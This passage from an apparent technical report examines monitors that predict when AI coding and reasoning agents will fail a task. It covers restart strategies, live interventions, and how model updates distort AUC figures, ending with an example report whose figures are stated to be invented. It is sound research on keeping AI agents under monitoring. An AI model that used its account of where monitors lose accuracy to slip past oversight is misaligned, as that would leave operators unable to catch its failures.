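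| | Cold restart | Restart with saved edits |
|---|---|---|
| Successes lost, of 80 stopped | 22 | 7 |
| Failures rescued, of 114 stopped | 23 | 33 |
| Success rate (66.6% without restarts) | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Extra tokens | 18% | 44% |

Cold restarts lost almost as many runs as they rescued, even though each new run had a fresh budget. This is consistent with the findings of Srinivasan and colleagues. Saving the edits led to 25 more solved runs, 15 of them because false alarms did less harm. The advantage over cold restarts was statistically significant for this model and for three models combined, but not for either of the other two alone.

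The token savings and the higher success rate therefore come from different settings. With restarts, the system used 20.5% to 43.8% more tokens than the agent alone. The monitor's accuracy also matters less if a mistaken stop does little harm. Testing random alarms with the same saved edits would show how much of the gain depends on FailFast.

### Intervening in live runs

The allocation experiments and the restart test by Srinivasan and colleagues replay recorded runs. Replay works for a cold restart because one recorded attempt can stand in for another. But it can't show how an agent would respond to a warning or to leftover edits.

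A monitor can perform much worse in live use than its AUC suggests. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that reached a pooled AUC of 0.94 on tasks absent from its training data. When it predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions from the HotPotQA benchmark, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%. For Qwen-3-8B, the monitor reduced success from 57% to 51%, and random interventions at the same rate reduced it to 49%.

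The AUC of 0.94 may mostly reflect differences between tasks, which would explain why the monitor did little better than random. But discrimination was not the only problem, since the gain was just 4.0 to 7.7 percentage points even when Vasudev and colleagues counted only interventions in runs that would otherwise have failed. Always choosing the better of two finished attempts would have added 6.7 to 11.0 points, but would have required a second attempt.

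They propose a simple test before deployment. Run the agent on about 50 tasks with and without the monitor. Let p be the failure rate without it, r the share of those failures that become successes with it, and d the share of successes that become failures. The success rate then changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only if p is greater than d ÷ (r + d). In ALFWorld, a simulated household where Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The failure rate had to exceed 82%, and it did. On the full set of 202 tasks, the success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with warnings.

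Some of these changes would happen without any intervention, because two runs of the same task can differ by chance. These chance changes inflate both r and d but don't bias the difference in success rate. The estimate of d is also rough, since an agent that fails 89% of the time succeeds on only five or six of 50 tasks. Running each task several times under both conditions would make the comparison more precise and provide the repeated runs needed for a within-task AUC.

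## How should results be reported when the model is updated?

A result for a failure predictor applies to the AI system that produced the runs. Providers change these systems often, sometimes without notice, so a report has to identify the *model version*, a fixed state of the system that includes its weights, prompt and tools. A pooled AUC alone is not enough to judge a predictor, even for a system that never changes.

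### Reporting on one version

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues recommend publishing three figures beside the pooled AUC: the within-unit AUC, the same-unit pair share and the gap between the two AUCs. The gap needs its own interval. For their probes of Laguna-XS.2 it was 0.107, with a 90% interval from 0.046 to 0.165. They also recommend comparing any rule for stopping runs with simply choosing better tasks on the same budget. A fuller list would be:

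| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, dates, definitions of unit and failure | Without them, nobody can tell what the AUC applies to |
| Numbers of runs, failures, units and mixed units | Precision depends on them, and the within-unit AUC covers only mixed units |
| Pooled and within-unit AUC, each with a 95% interval | The first helps to choose between units, the second between runs of one unit |
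| Weighting of the units | It can change the average, as in the CRASH trial |
| Same-unit pair share (w) | Together with the two AUCs, it gives the cross-unit AUC |
| AUC of a run-blind baseline | A monitor that does no better may only be detecting hard tasks |
| Point in the run at which the predictor gives its score | Later scores tend to be better, but leave less of the run to save |

Medical researchers face a closely related problem when a prediction model is based on data from several clusters (hospitals, studies or regions). *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) presents TRIPOD-Cluster, a 19-item checklist for reporting such models. Under the checklist, researchers should report the number of clusters at each stage, from the data identified to the data analysed, and the key dates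 and number of outcome events in each cluster. They should also report performance with intervals, both overall and for each cluster, and a measure of how much performance varies between clusters.

A vendor could apply these items to its customers almost unchanged. They fit repeated attempts at a task less well, because the checklist explicitly excludes repeated measurements of the same person. Reporting each task separately would also make little sense for a benchmark with 6,306 tasks, most of which have few or no failure-success pairs. Reporting the spread of the true AUCs across tasks would be more useful.

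AUCs also don't measure anything that depends on the size of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend adding a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness that takes the consequences of errors into account, and a plot of the scores for each outcome. The plot of the scores is especially useful after an update.

### A predictor that knows only the version

Suppose a customer's deployment fails on 30 of 100 runs before a model update and 10 of 100 after it. A predictor gives every run the failure rate of its model version, which is 0.3 before the update and 0.1 after.

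| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | after | 30 × 90 = 2,700 | 2,700 |
| before | before | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | 1,050 |
| after | after | 10 × 90 = 900 | 450 |
| after | before | 10 × 70 = 700 | 0 |

The AUC within the deployment is 4,200/6,400, or 0.656. Within each version it is exactly 0.50, because all runs of a version have the same score. Holding the deployment fixed removes differences between customers but not between versions.

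The earlier decomposition extends to this case. Let v be the share of same-unit pairs whose two runs also come from the same version. Then

within-unit AUC = v × same-version AUC + (1 − v) × cross-version AUC

Here v is 3,000/6,400, or 0.469, and the cross-version AUC is 2,700/3,400, or 0.794. The formula gives 0.469 × 0.5 + 0.531 × 0.794 = 0.656. With many units, we can substitute this expression into the pooled AUC formula, which then has separate terms for pairs from the same unit and version, pairs from the same unit but different versions, and pairs from different units.

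As updates become more frequent, v shrinks for the same reason that w shrinks as the number of units grows. If a deployment goes through 12 versions in a year, with equally many runs of each, at most a twelfth of its pairs come from the same version. The AUC within the deployment then mostly compares runs of different versions.

A monitor can benefit from this even if its input doesn't include the version. If the new version begins each run by writing a plan, a monitor trained on runs from both versions can learn to assign a lower risk of failure to runs that begin with a plan. It would reach 0.656 even if it couldn't distinguish failing runs from successful ones within either version.

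The problem arises when the unit is a customer or a deployment, because these continue across updates, and with any log that doesn't record the model version. If the unit is one model attempting one task, counting an updated model as a new model avoids the problem.

### When an update hides good ranking

An update can also make a good monitor look useless when runs from both versions are pooled. Suppose the monitor's score rises with transcript length, and the new version writes so much more that all its runs score higher than any run of the old version. Within each version, the monitor still ranks the failed run above the successful one in 80% of pairs.

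The 3,000 same-version pairs contribute 2,400 points. Among the cross-version pairs, the monitor correctly ranks only the 700 that pair a failed run from the new version with a successful run from the old one. The AUC within the deployment is therefore 3,100/6,400, or 0.48, although the AUC within each version is 0.80. Even perfect ranking within each version would raise the deployment's AUC to only 0.58.

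Comparing only runs of the same version reveals the good ranking within each version. Centring each version's scores also reveals it, and needs only a few dozen runs, whose outcomes need not be known. However, centring also removes any real difference in risk between the versions.

The shift also matters in use, because a stopping limit that wrongly flagged 5% of the old version's successes could flag nearly all of the new version's runs, even if the AUC within each version stayed the same. Plotting the scores for failures and successes separately for each version would show the problem.

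### Three things an update can change

An update can change how often the system fails, which inputs it fails on, and how its failures appear in the transcript. Each change damages a different part of a monitor's performance and requires different data to detect.

A change in the failure rate need not affect how well a monitor ranks runs, but it affects how far an operator can trust an alarm. Suppose a monitor flags half of all failures and a tenth of all successes, and an update reduces failures from 30 to 10 per 100 runs. In the 100 runs before the update, the monitor flags 15 failures and seven successes, so 68% of its alarms are right. In the 100 runs after the update, it flags five failures and nine successes, so 36% are right.

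Predictors that rely on difficulty perform worse when an update changes which inputs fail. If an update swapped the failure rates of the two Django tasks, so that django-10914 failed nine times in ten and django-10973 failed one time in ten, the overall failure rate would still be 50%. But the pooled AUC of a predictor using the old rates would drop from 0.90 to 0.10, while its within-task AUC would stay at 0.50.

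An update that changes the signs of failure lowers within-unit discrimination. If the new version no longer repeats commands when it is failing, a monitor that counts repeated commands could fall to chance even if every task's failure rate stayed the same. Only repeated runs of the new version, with checked outcomes, would reveal this.

Researchers' findings make all three kinds of change plausible. Cacioli (2026) recounts in *Beyond the Mean* that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. More recently, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in the provider's programming interface (API). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which summarizes the study, reports that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

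The form of the output often changes too. In a small manual check, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gave several Claude models the same programming requests. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in metadata objects, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the request was for Python, and Haiku 3.5 added explanations where it should have returned only code. A monitor could easily mistake a new wrapper for a sign of failure, or miss an error because the new version reports it differently.

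### Examples that an update breaks

A *negative flip* is an example that the old version of a model gets right and the new version gets wrong. Negative flips occur even when average accuracy rises, and *MUSCLE* (2024) found more of them in updates that brought smaller gains.

Cacioli's study shows that a small average gain can conceal large changes on individual questions. For each of two updates, the old and new models answered 2,000 exam questions ten times each. Qwen3-8B scored 2.8 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5-7B. The study counts 306 questions as improved and 254 as worse, based on a change of at least two correct answers in ten. This cut-off is lenient, because if a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by that much about half the time without any update. But chance can't explain the size of the changes, since half of these 560 questions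 moved by at least nine answers in ten.

The losses also differed by subject. Qwen3 got worse at law and better at economics, physics and psychology, while Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at the other three. A law firm and an engineering firm could therefore have opposite experiences of the same update, and a predictor that had learned the old version's weak subjects would be wrong about some of them. (The paper's counts of changed questions for the Llama update conflict, so the Qwen figures are the safer ones.)

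A single run per version is a poor way to find flips. If a model has a 50% success rate on a question under both versions, it will answer correctly before the update and incorrectly after it one time in four. In the Llama comparison, 329 questions appeared to change in single runs, but the ten-run comparison did not confirm 83 of them.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict negative flips in five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Among multiple-choice questions that the old model had answered correctly, where any failure of the new model is a flip, the new model's low confidence identified flips with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. Over all questions, the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.63, because low confidence also picks out questions that both versions get wrong, which are not flips.

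The old model's low confidence predicted flips with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.84 on multiple-choice questions, but with an AUC of only 0.44 to 0.64 on the programming tasks of the HumanEval benchmark. So knowing which tasks were hard for the old model doesn't always help predict which ones the update will break.

Sheng and Lu also compared the two versions directly. One of their signals, *likelihood drift*, measures how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one. On HumanEval, its AUC was 0.80 for one update and 0.54 for another. Some of this difference is chance, because each update had only 10 to 17 flips, but a signal that worked for the last update may not work for the next. They used one answer per question and version, so none of these AUCs is within-question.

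### Carrying a predictor to a new version

No published study seems to have trained a failure predictor on one version of a model, applied it unchanged to the next and measured its within-unit AUC. Sheng and Lu refitted their predictors for every update. The closest evidence comes from transferring predictors between different models or agent frameworks, which could be harder or easier than transferring them between successive versions.

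Task difficulty often carries over when the model or agent framework changes. For example, the success rates of Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a correlation of 0.86. Srinivasan and colleagues kept the model and changed the agent framework, which resembles an update to the prompt and tools. Across 7,102 tasks, success rates under the two frameworks had a rank correlation of 0.67. The true correlation is probably higher, because these collections have only about two runs per task, and chance variation in the observed rates lowers the correlation. But difficulty doesn't always carry over, as when the Llama models' results were used to estimate the difficulty of the OpenHands tasks.

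The evidence on within-unit discrimination is weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues trained predictors on within-task comparisons in one combination of model and framework and tested them in another. In all three transfers, the within-task AUC was at most 0.50. We can learn little about transfer from this, however, because the predictors were already at chance on the combination they were trained on.

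The hallucination detector LOTUS is a more informative case because it had a signal to transfer. It kept nearly all of that signal on Llama once the researchers had translated Llama's features into Qwen's. A monitor may therefore keep working after an update if its signal is strong and someone realigns its inputs. For coding agents, within-task AUCs are lower on stronger models, which is a reason not to assume this.

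### Too few failures per version

Splitting the data by version removes the confusion between versions but leaves fewer failures in each group. For the 100 runs after the update, which include ten failures, random scores give an AUC with a standard deviation of 0.097, so only an AUC of about 0.77 or higher could reliably be told apart from chance. For the 100 runs before the update, which include 30 failures, the threshold is about 0.68.

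The split matters much less if the question is whether the monitor works on average. Averaging the two same-version AUCs, weighted by pairs, lowers the limit to 0.65. Pooling all 200 runs would lower it only slightly further, to 0.64, so there is almost no reason to mix versions when estimating an average.

It is difficult to tell whether the monitor still works after the update. With these numbers of runs, the AUC would have to fall by about 0.3 for the operator to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. To detect an AUC of 0.60 on the new version alone, the operator would need about 730 runs with 73 failures. At 100 runs a month, that would take over seven months, and the provider may have replaced the version by then.

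The sample sizes suggested in medicine are even larger. In a companion paper of the same title, Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) cite a suggested minimum of 100 events and 100 non-events for assessing a prediction model, and add that even larger samples can give imprecise estimates. At a failure rate of 10%, observing 100 failures would take 1,000 runs of each version.

### Pinned versions and unannounced updates

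The simplest way to collect more runs of one version is to keep using it. Many providers let customers *pin* a version by using its dated model name, and also offer a general name, or *alias*, that points to whichever version is current. DeepSeek, for example, kept the alias deepseek-chat while replacing the model behind it several times.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine providers. All nine had dated or otherwise versioned model names, and five documented names that customers could pin. Only two published a central list showing which dated version each alias currently pointed to. None let outsiders verify that the model they were using was the one in the provider's safety evaluations. One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence for it.

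Pinning the model may not keep the whole system constant, because providers can change system prompts, safety classifiers and the rules that route requests between models without changing the model's name. Setting the sampling temperature to zero reduces variation within a version but doesn't guarantee that the version stays in service.

One recent case suggests that even a dated model name can be unreliable. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment with the same protocol and dated GPT-4o name. Its main measure averaged 1.18 over eight repeats in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight repeats in June. The paper describes an unannounced update as the only plausible explanation. That may be right, but nobody has confirmed it, and a fault in the experiment, such as a program that no longer reads the replies correctly,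 could also produce exact zeros.

The evidence in *Test Before You Deploy* is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed all its tests one day, but given the same request the next day, it wrote one that failed a test for safe encoding. The paper suggests an unannounced change in infrastructure, but two runs of an unchanged model can also differ in this way. Repeating the request many times on both days would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

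An operator can also keep the old version as a fallback. Sheng and Lu simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This gave a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points, in one of the three cases they highlight. In the other two, losses on requests that only the new model would have got right offset the benefit. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a gain in practice would probably be smaller. The fallback works only while the provider keeps the old version available.

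### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to document general-purpose models and monitor them after release. Abraham and Bucknall point out that such rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining when a change requires disclosure or a new evaluation. A provider planning an update may therefore not know whether it has to repeat its tests, and customers can't count on being told about the change.

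They propose three triggers for disclosure or re-evaluation: a change in capability, a measured change in behaviour and a change to a component of the system. The third matters most for a failure monitor. A new system prompt could change what a failed run looks like but leave every capability score the same, and without this trigger the operator would have no reason to retest the monitor. Customers who want to check for themselves may also find it difficult, because six of the nine providers had terms that restricted benchmarking or might discourage outside evaluation.

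### Re-running a fixed set of tasks

An operator who can't prevent updates can test for their effects by running the same tasks after each one. This also separates the effects of the update from those of other changes that happen at the same time. If the failure rate in a deployment falls from 30% to 10%, the model may have improved, or customers may have begun to send easier requests. Only an improvement in the model would lower the failure rate on a fixed set of tasks.

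*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh one. The fresh set matters because developers can, over time, tune a system to tasks they see repeatedly. The paper also proposes measuring drift as the share of requests for which two successive versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. It notes that this measure misses changes in the content of an answer, so correctness must still be checked separately.

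Any such measure needs a baseline, because the same version of a system can give different results on repeated runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites rates of such disagreement of 2.8% and 7.0% for the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The rates can be much higher for agents. If an agent fails a task 30% of the time, two runs of the same version have different outcomes 42% of the time. An operator should therefore run the old version twice and compare the drift after the update with the difference between those two runs.

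The set should include many mixed tasks, meaning tasks that the model sometimes fails and sometimes completes. With fifty tasks of three failures and seven successes each, 500 runs in total, the smallest detectable AUC would be 0.58. With 500 ordinary runs and a failure rate of 10%, it would be 0.62, and most of the comparisons would be between runs of different tasks.

An update changes which tasks are mixed, so the report should give the within-task AUCs before and after the update, both for all mixed tasks and for only those mixed under both versions.

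### Partial pooling across versions

*Partial pooling* uses results from earlier versions to improve the estimate of the latest version's AUC. It treats versions the way a random-effects meta-analysis treats hospitals, and pulls the latest version's estimate towards the average across versions.

Partial pooling makes estimates more stable, but it can hide the loss of performance that an operator is looking for. Suppose a monitor's AUC averaged 0.70 over earlier versions of the model, with a standard deviation of 0.085 between the true AUCs for those versions. On 100 runs of the new version, ten of them failures, its AUC is 0.50. Partial pooling gives an estimate of about 0.61, so a monitor that had stopped working would still appear somewhat useful.

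The method also needs several versions to estimate how much they vary, and two are far too few. It assumes that the new version resembles the earlier ones, which is reasonable for a small correction but doubtful for a new generation of the model. A report that uses the method should therefore also give the new version's own AUC and interval.

### Dated reports

A report should at least give the dates of the runs, the exact version name and any known changes to the prompt or tools. It should also state when the result stops being valid. A sensible default is to treat the within-unit AUC as valid only for the version tested, and to keep using the old task failure rates as a baseline until new ones are available.

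The predictor should have its own version number. TRIPOD-Cluster recommends reporting any updates to the prediction model and its performance afterwards, but "model" there means the predictor, not the AI system whose failures it predicts. In failure prediction, both can change. If a vendor retrains its monitor in the same week that the agent receives a new model, nobody can tell which change moved the AUC unless the vendor also runs the old monitor on the updated agent's transcripts. This takes little extra work because it requires no new agent runs.

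### An example report

The short example report below uses invented figures for a monitor that scores a coding agent's runs at turn ten. A run fails if the software tests do not pass. The fixed set has 60 tasks, with ten runs of each task per version. The unit is one version attempting one task, and the within-task AUC weights tasks by their number of pairs. The live runs come from one customer, and the monitor and its alarm limit are the same throughout. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

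| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In service | 1 March to 30 June | from 1 July |
| Fixed set: failed runs | 220 of 600 | 132 of 600 |
| Fixed set: mixed tasks | 30 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Fixed set: pooled AUC | 0.74 (0.65 to 0.83) | 0.72 (0.62 to 0.82) |
| Fixed set: within-task AUC | 0.61 (0.54 to 0.68) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Fixed set: same-unit pair share | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Run-blind baseline: pooled AUC of the task's failure rate under the previous version | 0.79 | 0.81 |
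| Live runs: failed | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Live runs: AUC within the version | 0.67 (0.55 to 0.79) | 0.62 (0.43 to 0.81) |
| Live runs: failures flagged | 14 of 30 | 5 of 10 |
| Live runs: successes flagged | 7 of 70 | 27 of 90 |

The pooled AUC hardly changed, but that is not enough to show that the monitor still works after the update. The tasks' old failure rates have a higher pooled AUC than the monitor under both versions, so the vendor should use those rates to decide which tasks to attempt. The within-task AUC fell by 0.08 (interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.03), which may be due to chance. Still, there is no good evidence that the monitor can distinguish version 2's failed attempts at a task from its successful ones, so the vendor should not use it to stop runs until further repeats provide such evidence. The monitor now flags 30% of successful live runs, up from 10%,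 so the vendor needs to reset the alarm limit even if flagged runs only go to a reviewer.
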